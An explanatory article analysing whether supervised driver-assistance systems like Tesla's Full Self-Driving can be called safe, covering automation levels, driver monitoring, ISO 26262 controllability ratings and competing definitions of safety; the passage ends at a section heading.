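# Whether driver-assistance systems that require constant human supervision can be called safe

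## What a supervised driving system does and what it asks of the driver

A driver-assistance system does part of the driving while a person remains the driver. The simplest ones hold a steady speed and a set distance from the car in front. The most advanced ones on sale steer, brake, accelerate and follow a route through city streets, but their makers still require the driver to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. A supervised system is one that steers and controls speed continuously under that requirement. An intervention is when the driver takes over the steering, braking or acceleration. The best-known supervised system is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually shortened to FSD.

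In its November 2026 launch video for version 15 of FSD, Tesla called the software nine times safer than a human. That ratio compares miles driven per major collision with Tesla's own estimate of the US average. Yet Tesla's owner's manual tells drivers to watch the road at all times. In a February 2026 copy of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a support page for owners, the company credited FSD with "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and a few lines later told drivers, "Do not become complacent." If the car drives so much more safely than a person, it is not obvious why a person has to watch it. The explanation starts with how the car and the driver divide the work.

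### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Carmakers and regulators describe the division of driving between car and driver with a scale of six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' standards body SAE International, defines the levels. Supervised systems are Level 2, and Levels 3 and 4 are the useful comparison.

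| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed | The system, with the driver correcting it | The system | The system |
| Who watches for hazards | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who acts when the system cannot cope | The driver, with or without a warning | The driver, when the system asks | The system, which brings the car to a safe place |

In *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis applies the table's three levels to one traffic-jam feature. Tellis did the work for a consortium of six carmakers, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota. In the example, the car is on a straight road with the feature switched on when debris, which the feature cannot handle, falls from a truck into its path. At Level 2, the feature need not detect the debris, so the driver has to see it and brake or steer. At Level 3, the driver may be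 looking elsewhere, so the car has to detect that it is nearing its limits and warn the driver early enough to take the wheel. At Level 4, the car has to reach a safe stopping place by itself, even if the person inside never responds.

Level 3 still leaves the driver a little work. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, published by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, notes that in rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, the driver may have to take over without a request from the car.

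At Level 2, the driver normally gets no request to take control, and must be ready to do so "with or without warning", in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the automation is not required to warn of a problem, and that the driver is supposed to notice it and step in. A Level 2 car may well sound an alarm when its software detects a fault, but if the cameras have missed a pedestrian, the software detects no fault and the car keeps driving without a warning.

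Official descriptions of Level 2 therefore stress that the person in the car is driving. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sums up the level as "You drive, you monitor." According to SAE's chart for the public, which the education campaign PAVE (2026) hands out, the user is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

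SAE International defines each level by the roles that the design assigns to the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does. The levels do not measure how good the car is. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. According to Koopman, a Level 2 system is distinguished by the manufacturer's statement that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. An advanced system might be practically indistinguishable from a driverless taxi and still be Level 2 because the manufacturer says a human is responsible.

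Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that with version 15 of FSD, customers would soon get the same software that runs the company's robotaxis, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. Customers must still supervise it. To run without a driver, their cars would have to join Tesla's fleet management and stay inside its mapped service areas. Tesla expects this to begin around the second quarter of 2027.

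So a buyer who reads "Level 2" as a low mark for skill or as a safety certificate has misread it. Koopman wrote on his Safe Autonomy blog, in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), that J3016 is not a safety standard and does not claim to be one, and that a vehicle that meets only its bare minimum is unlikely to be safe. Misreading the levels matters because, as Kim, Novakazi and colleagues found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), users consider them when deciding which car to buy, although the topics the taxonomy covers do not match what those users need to know.

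### From keeping a lane to crossing a city

Level 2 systems vary widely in what they can do. A car qualifies if it can follow its lane round a bend while matching the speed of the car ahead. Tesla's version of this is Autosteer, which the company intends for multi-lane roads with clear lane markings. General Motors sells Super Cruise, which Motor Authority ranked highest among the hands-free systems that work on limited highways in the United States. FSD is also Level 2, but according to Tesla's *About Self-Driving* it attempts junctions, stop signs, roundabouts and turns as well. Engineers informally call such a system "Level 2+".

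A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which its maker designs it. One system's domain might be well-marked motorways in daylight. FSD has a very wide domain, since Tesla tells owners they can use it on any type of road, at any speed below 85 mph.

Koopman argues that the car should enforce these limits itself, by not engaging outside them or by handing back control in an orderly way. He reasons that a driver cannot tell how faded a lane marking has to be before the camera loses it, or when haze becomes fog. FSD enforces some of its limits. It will not run with the headlights set to off, and it may become unavailable when something blocks a camera. But Tesla also says that rain, snow, fog or direct sun can "significantly degrade performance", and the driver has to judge when that has happened.

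A wider domain also changes what the driver has to supervise. A driver using plain lane centring knows that the car will not stop for red lights and so brakes at every one, while a driver using FSD has to watch for the rare red light at which the car fails to stop. Koopman says drivers can understand and plan around a limitation like lane centring's, and he thinks a car that stops at most traffic lights but not quite all is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it explains why adding abilities to a supervised system need not make it easier to supervise.

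### A drive across San Francisco

TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a trip with Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver who estimates that he uses the system about 95% of the time. His Model Y drove through residential areas, past roadworks on Geary Boulevard and up Twin Peaks, then parked itself at the Christmas Tree Point lookout. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y manual (July 2026 edition, which predates version 15), sets out what the driver must do on a trip like this.

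Before setting off, the driver picks one of five speed profiles. "Sloth" stays at or below the speed limit, and "Mad Max" is the fastest and changes lanes most often. The driver enters a destination and touches a button on the screen. The car then shifts out of Park, pulls out of its space and starts to navigate.

When another car backs out of a driveway on a residential street, FSD slows down or stops. If the other car halts partway across the lane, FSD steers round it where there is room. The driver has to watch for mistakes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, from the Dutch edition of the Model S manual of August 2026, states that the system may fail to detect pedestrians and cyclists or to react properly to them. FSD may also break traffic rules, pick the wrong lane, turn without signalling or fail to give way to an emergency vehicle. It can "suddenly swerve even when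 driving conditions appear normal and straightforward".

At a junction, the car stops for the light or sign, waits and turns. Tesla's manual gives its most demanding instruction here, telling drivers to "NEVER make assumptions" about whether FSD will stop or continue. The driver is responsible for deciding whether to stop or go. Taken literally, this means that at every junction the driver must work out what to do, as if driving by hand, check that the car is doing the same, and override it if it isn't.

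Tesla lists situations where the driver may have to intervene, including construction zones such as the one on Geary Boulevard, narrow roads with oncoming cars, merges onto fast roads, debris, and unprotected turns across high-speed traffic. It says the list covers only a fraction of the possible scenarios. FSD changes lanes without the driver's confirmation. The turn signal may not cancel a lane change that has already begun, in which case the driver has to use the steering wheel or another control.

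The driver can intervene by braking, steering or pressing a button on the wheel. Tesla treats intervening as an ordinary part of using FSD and recommends practising it somewhere without other road users. When the software detects that it cannot steer, a chime sounds and the screen shows "Take over immediately". The manual does not guarantee this warning for errors that the software has not detected.

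Tesla cautions that the car's on-screen picture of its surroundings may leave out objects and signals that FSD takes into account. Version 15 replaces that picture with a generated video in which arrows mark planned turns and pins mark planned parking spots. The reviewer for techAU welcomed the change because the hardest part of supervising FSD had always been working out what the car was about to do.

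### What happens when the driver looks away

Driver monitoring means the cameras or sensors that check whether the driver is attentive, and the warnings and lock-outs that follow when the driver is not. Older versions of FSD relied on the driver periodically tugging the steering wheel, while current versions use a cabin camera.

According to the Tesla manual, if the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, the screen shows a warning, which clears once the driver looks back. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the screen prompts the driver to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver ignores these prompts, the warnings escalate, and then FSD shuts off for the rest of the trip. If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and pulls over.

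A shut-off of this kind is called a "strikeout". Five strikeouts bring a one-week suspension, but each one lapses if the driver goes three and a half days without another. A driver locked out once every four days would therefore never be suspended.

Tesla tells European owners that the monitoring may fail to alert an inattentive driver, and that the absence of a warning does not make it acceptable to stop supervising. The monitoring's strictness also varies. *Issue 412* of Tesletter, a newsletter for Tesla owners, reported in mid-2026 that version 14.3.3 gave quick warnings in the Mad Max profile but let a driver in the Standard profile use a phone for extended periods. The newsletter described no test method, so this is weak evidence, and it conflicts with the manual's statement that a handheld device in view triggers a reminder. According to the version 15 release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's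 *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the camera now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, but the monitoring is less strict in the higher-speed profiles.

When someone blames a crash on an inattentive driver, Koopman wants investigators to ask whether the monitoring detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to lower the risk, such as driving more cautiously or coming to a safe stop. FSD's pull-over procedure is one such response, but it starts only after the camera has detected the inattention and the driver has ignored several warnings.

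### The state of deployment, and what "safe" could mean

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD, which still requires supervision, to customers in the United States on 21 November 2026, starting with its early-access group. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has promised a wide release in December. Tesla offers FSD in around 20 markets, including some European countries that accepted a Dutch approval of April 2026. Waymo, by contrast, runs Level 4 taxis in mapped areas with no human driver, but according to NHTSA's July 2026 guidance, nobody could buy a Level 4 car for private use.

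Tesla's nine-times figure comes from the driving records of cars with their owners at the wheel. The instruction to keep watching concerns what those cars might do if the owners were not paying attention. A claim that FSD is "safe" could therefore mean any of three things. Safety without intervention is how safely the car would drive if nobody corrected it. Safety with an attentive driver is how safely the car and driver perform together when the driver supervises as instructed. Safety with ordinary drivers is how safely they perform together when the driver pays as much attention as real owners do.

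## Deciding what the word "safe" is applied to

After a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla responded that its earlier system, Autopilot, makes drivers safer "when used properly by an attentive driver". *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, reports this response. Tesla's claim is about attentive drivers, and the nine-times figure for version 15 of FSD is about ordinary drivers, so neither shows how safe the car would be without a driver supervising it.

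An invented example shows how far apart these things can be. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error, meaning one that would end in a collision if nobody intervened, once every 10,000 miles. Without intervention, the car collides once every 10,000 miles. To get the figure with a driver, multiply the error rate by the missed share, which is the fraction of dangerous errors that the driver fails to correct in time. An attentive driver who misses one error in 1,000 has a collision every 10 million miles. An ordinary driver who misses one in 50 has a collision every 500,000 miles. (The sum leaves out collisions that other road users cause, and those that a clumsy intervention causes.)

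If the next version errs only once every 100,000 miles, it is ten times safer without intervention. But if its owners relax and start missing one error in five, they still have a collision every 500,000 miles. Better software helps ordinary drivers only if the error rate falls faster than the share of errors they miss rises.

The arithmetic doesn't show which of these figures deserves the word "safe", and people disagree about that.

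### The car and driver as one system

An ordinary car would soon leave the road with nobody at the wheel, but people don't call it unsafe for that reason. They judge its brakes and steering by what happens when a driver uses them. On this view, a supervised system is also equipment for a driver to use, so its safety should be judged with a driver supervising it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that a person using driver assistance generally has similar responsibilities to a person driving a car without it, which is consistent with this view.

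There is also an engineering reason to assess the driver and the software together. Hazards can arise between parts that each work as intended, for instance when a warning sounds on time but the driver mistakes it for the seat-belt chime. A test of the software alone would miss such hazards. When NHTSA studied automated lane centring, it used systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system, including people, control one another.

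If "safe" describes the system and driver together, anyone who calls the pair safe has to specify what kind of driver they mean. A manufacturer that assumes an attentive driver is assuming that the part most likely to fail will work, which is no more acceptable than rating brakes on the assumption that they never wear.

The maker can answer that the instructions are part of the product, and that ignoring them is misuse, like taking the guard off a saw. This answer is good where the misuse is unusual and deliberate, but much weaker where using the product as intended makes the instructions hard to follow, and drivers tend to pay less attention as a system proves reliable. Koopman (2023), in *Defining Safety For Shared Human/Computer Driver Responsibility*, argued against treating automated steering as driver assistance at all, and suggested grouping systems by whether the person is driving,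 intervening when asked, or not paying attention.

### The machine without its corrector

If one person keeps making mistakes that would kill someone and a second person keeps preventing the deaths, calling the first person safe gives them credit for the second person's work. People who apply this reasoning to cars reject the bicycle comparison because a bicycle makes no decisions. An ordinary car doesn't judge gaps in traffic either, but FSD chooses when to enter a junction and can choose wrongly.

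An article in Communications of the ACM uses a thought experiment to illustrate the position of a person who must correct a machine's errors. You and a teammate have an assignment, but only your teammate has seen the instructions. Your teammate may become unable to continue, and you would then have to finish the work immediately and without notice. If the team fails, the fault is entirely yours. The article calls this "leftover allocation", in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume that the human will do the remaining tasks, without checking whether a person can do them all. This criticism undermines the assumption that a machine's errors stop mattering once someone has the job of catching them, although it is directed at a design practice and does not prove that "safe" must refer to the machine alone.

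This view is most convincing when a maker compares its car with a human driver. Nobody corrects the human in that comparison, so a like-for-like claim that the car drives better than a person would need the car's record without corrections, and the nine-times figure is not such a record.

Judging safety only by how the system drives by itself is less useful as advice to a buyer. A system might crash every 10,000 miles by itself but have such good driver monitoring that ordinary owners have half as many serious crashes with it as without it. A buyer who chose a car without the system because it was called "unsafe" would be worse off. A defender of this view can reply that a product may be worth using even though its own driving is unsafe. That is consistent, but "unsafe" then describes what to expect if the driver looks away or faints, and a buyer can't rely on it to decide whether to use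 the product.

### The drivers the system really gets

A third view is that a system can be called safe only if it performs safely with the people who buy and use it. Some of them may read text messages when they should be watching the road, and if the car hits a pedestrian, the injury is the same whether or not the driver had agreed to pay attention.

Koopman writes that a safe Level 2 system has to respect the limits of human performance, and that makers should reduce the risk from misuse they can reasonably foresee. He gives examples of such misuse. Drivers have hung objects on steering wheels to fool the sensors that detect hands, and have held phones above the wheel so that a gaze-tracking camera registers them as watching the road. Some appear to have bought advanced systems intending to use them to get home drunk. Koopman accepts that no maker can stop every sophisticated abuse, but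 he argues that makers should still try to reduce it.

On this view, driver monitoring is part of what makes the product safe or unsafe. If two cars had the same driving software but different monitoring, one could be safe and the other unsafe. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, Koopman pointed out that SAE's J3016 describes driver monitoring as useful but does not require it. He thought a safe Level 2 car needed "effective" monitoring, but admitted in 2021 that nobody yet knew which technology would prove effective at scale.

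On this view, the verdict on a system depends on who uses it. If cautious people buy one brand and reckless people buy another, identical systems get different verdicts. An update that changes how people behave can also change the verdict. Before release there are no ordinary drivers to observe, so a regulator has to predict what they will do. These inconveniences don't show that the view is wrong, since the safety of a bridge also depends on which lorries cross it. But they do mean that a claim of safety has to come with a software version, a period and a population.

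A fleet average isn't any individual driver's risk, so a careful buyer has some grounds to object that other people's carelessness is irrelevant to them. But many of the drivers in the fleet figures presumably intended to pay attention too.

### Cruise control, autopilots and learner drivers

People on all sides of this dispute argue from familiar cases in which a person supervises a machine or another person. These cases differ in important ways from a supervised system on city streets.

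| | Who corrects | Preparation for correcting | Usual time to react | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cruise control | A driver who is already steering | Ordinary licence | Seconds, with the hazard in view | Mostly traffic that the machine ignores |
| Aircraft autopilot | Pilots | Professional training | Often minutes at cruising height, far less near the ground | Outside events or the machine |
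| Learner with an instructor | An instructor with a second brake pedal | Training for this job | Seconds | Mostly the learner |
| Supervised system in a city | The owner | Ordinary licence | Seconds or less | Traffic or the machine |

Plain cruise control holds a speed and does not respond to traffic, so without an attentive driver the car would run into a queue ahead. Yet hardly anyone calls cruise control unsafe, and this makes it the best example for those who judge car and driver together. But a driver using cruise control still has to steer, which keeps them looking at the road, and what the system leaves to the driver is the same every time. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) classes cruise control as an "assistive" feature because the driver keeps continuous control of some part of the driving. In a supervised car, the driver does not continuously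 control steering or speed.

Cruise control also suggests a distinction between leaving a hazard to the driver and creating one. If it suddenly accelerated by itself, people would call that a defect. Koopman draws a similar line between limitations, which drivers can plan around, and misbehaviours, such as a sudden swerve or braking too abrupt for an ordinary driver to compensate for. He considers a misbehaviour a design defect even if the manual clearly warns of it.

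The distinction between creating a hazard and leaving the driver to handle one is less clear for a car that stops at nearly every red light. When it runs one, the driver is not already braking because the car has almost always stopped by itself. For practical purposes the car has created the hazard, even though you could say it only left the stopping to the driver, so the comparison with cruise control no longer helps the maker.

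An airliner's autopilot also needs supervision, and airline travel is extremely safe. This again favours judging the whole system, but the human half of that system consists of professionals who train for the work and, at cruising height, usually have time to work out what is wrong. Even with these advantages, supervision may not be enough. Communications of the ACM cites the Boeing 737 MAX 8, whose automation contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both planes had two trained pilots. If supervision by professionals did not make that automation safe, a driver-assistance system can't be made safe merely by a manual that requires its owner to supervise it.

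Those who judge the machine alone often cite the example of a learner driver and an instructor. A learner who completes fifty lessons without a crash hasn't shown that she can drive, because the instructor had a brake pedal and may have used it. Driving examiners apply the same reasoning, and normally fail a candidate who completes the route only because the examiner took control. People therefore already have to show that they can drive safely without intervention before they are allowed to drive alone.

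Society also lets learners drive on public roads. A supervised lesson can be acceptably safe even though the learner is not yet a safe driver. Much of the argument about supervised systems comes from using the word "safe" both for the system alone and for the system with a human supervising it.

The comparison with a driving instructor overstates how well a car's owner can supervise. An instructor is trained, expects mistakes and sees them often. Frequent errors seem to help. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) found that drivers who ran into a system's limits monitored it better. The owner of a very good supervised car is more like an instructor whose pupil makes one dangerous mistake a year. In his 2021 guide, Koopman thought that a car able to turn at intersections was already beyond what an untrained driver could reasonably supervise, and that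 it was probably a test vehicle, which needs a specially trained safety driver. This was his judgement rather than an experimental finding, but Tesla has since released that ability to its customers, so his view can now be compared with a crash record.

The cases support different verdicts depending on what is being called safe. Someone who says that a car drives better than a person is describing the system alone, and needs evidence that it is safe without human intervention. Someone who says that a product is safe to sell is describing the system together with the drivers who will actually supervise it. Safety with an attentive driver is a sensible engineering goal, and if a system can't meet it, there is little reason to consider the other two claims. But it is a weak assurance to give the public, because it leaves out the failure people most worry about, which is a driver not paying attention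 when the system makes a mistake.

### How engineers already count on the driver

The appeal to an attentive driver predates FSD. It is part of ISO 26262, the international standard on hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. An engineer using the standard first lists possible malfunctions, such as the steering pulling to one side. For each hazard that could follow, the engineer rates the severity of the injuries, the exposure (roughly, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter) and the controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions.

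Controllability is rated from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together with the ratings for exposure and severity, it determines how strict the safety requirements are. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the scheme as a sum of the three ratings. The worst ratings, E4 for exposure, S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, add up to 10 and require ASIL D, the most demanding Automotive Safety Integrity Level. If the engineer decides that drivers can normally handle the malfunction, C3 becomes C2, the sum drops to 9 and the requirement eases to ASIL C, so the system can be engineered to a less strict standard because the driver is expected to be able to control it.

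This calculation assumes an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. Shinde and colleagues add that the classes also assume the driver is paying attention. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262*, the rating will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards because the person may be unable to control the car at all. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues more broadly that more automation leaves drivers less available to help, which pushes some systems into stricter levels. A supervised system falls between these cases. Its driver is assumed to be attentive, so an engineer may still choose C2, but the automation has taken over much of the activity that kept the driver attentive.

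According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an annex of the standard equates controllability class C2 with at least 90% of drivers or other road users usually being able to avoid harm. A series of European projects called RESPONSE, which ran from 1998 to 2008, led to a code of practice for driver-assistance systems, as EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) recounts. In his blog post *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), Koopman noted that the older code put a lot of weight on controllability. He thought this made sense because the safety argument for driver assistance typically ends with the driver being responsible, and a responsible driver has to be able to overrule a malfunctioning system.

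The code's example of a C2 test uses ordinary people who do not know what is about to happen. The maker needs at least 20 valid trials, and the driver must cope in all of them. The minimum is 20 because, if only 85% of drivers could cope, the chance that all 20 would do so is 0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 3.9%. Success in all 20 trials is therefore good evidence, at the usual 5% cut-off, that at least 85% of drivers can cope. The code accepts this as sufficient for C2.

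| Share of drivers who can really cope | Chance that all 20 cope |
|---|---|
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 81.8% |

As the table shows, the test is weak at distinguishing good from very good. A malfunction that one driver in ten can't handle passes about one time in eight. To rule out a success rate below 90% with the same confidence, a maker would need 29 successes out of 29, and to rule out one below 99% it would need 299 out of 299. The calculation also assumes that the volunteers resemble the eventual customers. Someone who has spent half an hour in an unfamiliar test car is probably more alert than an owner who has commuted in the car for more than two years without incident.

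More important for supervised systems, a controllability class describes what happens once a hazard arises, not how often the driver will have to cope with one. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions that its other requirements are supposed to make extremely rare. At ASIL D, the target for hardware is less than one failure per 100 million operating hours. If 15% of drivers fail to cope with an event that rare, very little harm follows. But if a supervised system makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and drivers miss 15% of those errors, there is a collision about every 670 hours.

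ISO 26262 also leaves out errors that occur when nothing is broken, such as software mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow while the camera works perfectly. ISO 21448 covers these errors. Its introduction states that an acceptable level of safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from every hazard of the intended function, including hazards from insufficient performance as well as from failures (ISO, 2022). A maker who follows it can't excuse a missed pedestrian by pointing out that no component failed. Koopman takes the same approach to people when he demands that makers plan for foreseeable misuse. If a maker can predict that some owners will watch films, that is a hazard to design for, just like glare.

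The engineering standards support judging car and driver together, but only if engineers who rely on the driver give grounds for believing that drivers can do what the design requires. A warning in the manual does not show that they can.

### What counts as safe enough

Judging a system as used by ordinary drivers still requires a threshold. ISO's threshold is the absence of unreasonable risk, and US regulators use the same phrase. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists the factors that count in the United States: the product's usefulness, the number of people exposed to the hazard, the severity and likelihood of harm, the state of the art, the alternative designs available and the feasibility of removing the risk. In practice, regulators apply the test to one behaviour at a time. Tesla recalled cars in 2022 because their software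 let them roll through stop signs, and a good overall crash record would not have excused that. The standard's main advantage is that it can be applied to individual behaviours in this way. Its main drawback is that two competent engineers can disagree about what is "unreasonable" without either having made a mistake.

A comparison with human drivers seems more objective, but the result depends on which drivers are chosen. A German government ethics commission adopted this comparison in 2017, saying that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if the technology promises less harm than human driving. The industry calls this a positive risk balance. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, used US figures for 2019 to show how much the choice of drivers matters. Alcohol played a part in 28% of fatal crashes and speed in 26%, so sober drivers who keep to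 the limit do much better than the average. Massachusetts had 0.51 deaths per 100 million miles, South Carolina 1.73 and the country as a whole 1.11. A system with half the national death rate would have done slightly worse than the average driver in Massachusetts.

The size of the margin to demand is also a matter of judgement. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues in which a system counted as tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, and as broadly acceptable if it was a hundred times as safe. Koopman has also proposed a factor of 100, which is ten for uncertainty multiplied by ten for the possibility that the risk shifts onto different people, but neither ten comes from a measurement. Both the survey and Koopman's proposal concern cars that drive themselves.

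A third kind of threshold requires only that a new system be no worse than what is already on the road. Engineers call it GAMAB, a French acronym for "overall at least as good", and the legal test of equivalent safety is related. Koopman gives the human driver as an example of the existing system. For a supervised system, a closer comparison is the same car with the feature switched off.

The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet with a fatality rate 10% below that of human drivers, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack. Switching on the computer driver makes these cars more dangerous than driving them by hand, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the brakes. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They also report a 2023 analysis by Goodall, in which early adopters of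 one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off, while the cars still compared well with the US fleet. One estimate from early adopters can't establish how current systems perform, but it does show that the hypothetical case is plausible and that a car using a supervised feature can compare well with the average car even when the same car is safer with the feature off.

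### Safety as more than low risk

All of these thresholds define safety by how much harm to expect. Philosophers who have examined the concept think this leaves something out. In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) complained that researchers study safety a great deal but rarely say what it is, and tend to define it indirectly through engineering procedures and classifications. A controllability class is a fair example of such an indirect definition.

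Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people frequently use "safe" in the comparative, as in "safer than", and took this as evidence against treating it as an all-or-nothing term. The comparative sense suits a buyer choosing between two cars, but a regulator still has to make a yes-or-no decision.

Möller, Hansson and Peterson argued in *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (2006) that safety depends on how well we know the risk, and also on how probable and severe the harm is. They rejected the simplest definition, which treats safety as the opposite of risk, so that a thing is safe to the extent that harm is improbable or slight. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, also concludes from engineering practice that an adequate concept of safety has to include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

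Engineers add an extra barrier even when they estimate that it will almost never be needed, which is some evidence that safety means more than low estimated risk. If that were all it meant, the barrier would add almost nothing to safety, whereas the practice makes sense if safety includes protection against the estimate being wrong. A more modest explanation is that engineers know they make mistakes and that improbable failures can still happen, so they take additional care when the stakes are high. One can accept this and still define safety as low risk, provided the risk estimate accounts for possible error.

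For a buyer or a regulator, the two accounts lead to much the same conclusion. Suppose a new software version has covered 10 million miles without a death. At the 2019 US rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 0.11 deaths over that distance, so they would probably have a clean record too. A system with ten times that death rate would still have about a one-in-three chance of showing no deaths. Now suppose an older version has the same estimated death rate as the new one, but over a billion miles. Möller would say that the new version is less safe because we know less about it, while someone who equates safety with low risk would say that the new version's risk might turn out to be much higher. Neither should assume that the new version is as safe as the older one without further evidence.

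In *Safe Design* (2006), Hansson also draws a lesson from the *Titanic*, which had a hull divided into watertight compartments but too few lifeboats. He concludes that improving the early barriers does not justify cutting back the later ones. In a supervised car, the software is the early barrier and the driver is the later one. A maker that loosens driver monitoring because the software has improved does what Hansson warns against, unless it can show that the software's dangerous errors have fallen by more than the share of them that drivers miss will rise.

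### Whether lives saved should settle it

Koopman and Widen argue that a system might not be acceptably safe even if everyone were certain that it reduced the total number of deaths. They consider lower total risk necessary but not sufficient. Their argument is about the computer driver in any automated car, whether or not a person is supervising.

Their reasons are partly about who gets hurt. They ask the reader to imagine that deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall's more realistic case of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians bear an added risk, without being asked, for the benefit of people inside cars.

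Another reason has to do with conduct. Courts do not excuse a driver who runs a red light because of decades of good driving. The authors argue that saving 1,000 lives would not excuse a homicide either, and they would hold a computer driver to the same rule. They also want makers to follow the industry's own safety standards, partly because a system's effect on total deaths can't be known when it is released. The United States had about one death per 74 million miles when they wrote, so a company with a few million miles of driving had almost no evidence about its system's death rate.

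The reply is that people also die while a safer technology is delayed. Koopman and Widen attribute the best-known version of this argument to Kalra and Groves, whose 2017 RAND report popularised the idea that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should go on sale. Road crashes killed 36,096 people in the United States in 2019. If a technology could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 3,600 more people would die if it were delayed by a year. These victims are harder to identify than a child at a school bus, but their deaths matter as much, even if they get less publicity. The same reasoning applies to Goodall's example, since a person who didn't know whether they would be in a car or on foot would have good reason to prefer the world with 900 fewer deaths.

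That is a serious argument, and concern about who gets hurt does not by itself defeat it. Anyone who would forbid the system in Goodall's example should be able to justify 900 additional deaths. The argument's weak point is that it assumes the only alternative to the current system is no improvement at all. If a maker could cheaply correct the behaviour that endangers pedestrians, the current system should be compared with the corrected one, which would prevent the 100 pedestrian deaths.

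Alternatives to a supervised system are especially easy to find because the car already exists and has a driver. The owner can switch the feature off and keep the emergency braking. The maker can keep the feature and tighten the monitoring, or restrict it to roads where drivers correct it well. Even someone who would decide only by lives saved therefore needs to know how many lives the feature saves compared with these options, given its actual drivers, and a comparison with the average American car does not show that.

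## Measuring how safely the car would drive without its driver

Multiplying the rate of dangerous errors by the share that the driver misses leaves out crashes that the driver could not have prevented. With those included:

crashes per mile = (dangerous errors per mile × missed share) + crashes per mile that the driver could not have prevented

This is simple bookkeeping, not an industry formula. The last term covers crashes that don't start with the software, such as when another driver rear-ends the car at a red light. A software error too sudden for anyone to correct counts as a missed error.

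This example compares two invented systems and leaves out the last term. System A makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, but its driver misses only one in 600. System B makes one every million miles, and its driver, who has relaxed because the car is so reliable, misses one in six.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per dangerous error | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Missed share | 1 in 600 | 1 in 6 |
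| Miles per crash with the driver | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Miles per crash without the driver | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Without the driver, against an average driver who has a major crash every 660,000 miles | About 66 times worse | About 1.5 times better |

The two systems have the same crash record, but without their drivers A would crash 100 times as often as B.

These numbers are close to Tesla's. In October 2026 the company reported 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with its estimate of 660,164 miles for the average US driver. FSD could be like A, like B or somewhere in between, and we can't tell which from the crash figure alone, because it depends on the share of dangerous errors that drivers miss. If FSD's drivers miss 11% of them, the car alone would crash about as often as the average driver. For the same crash record, the smaller the missed share,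 the more often the car alone would crash.

Restoring the last term lowers the break-even point. If half of FSD's collisions were ones the driver could not have prevented, the car alone would match the average driver at a missed share of about 6%.

In *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval, Tesla credits its low collision rates to the software together with driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over, rather than to the software alone. It says the combination is safer than manual driving "even when individual performance metrics may not reflect perfection", and that judging FSD only by how it carries out manoeuvres would mischaracterise it. This is a fair defence of the product as people use it.

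### Counting critical interventions

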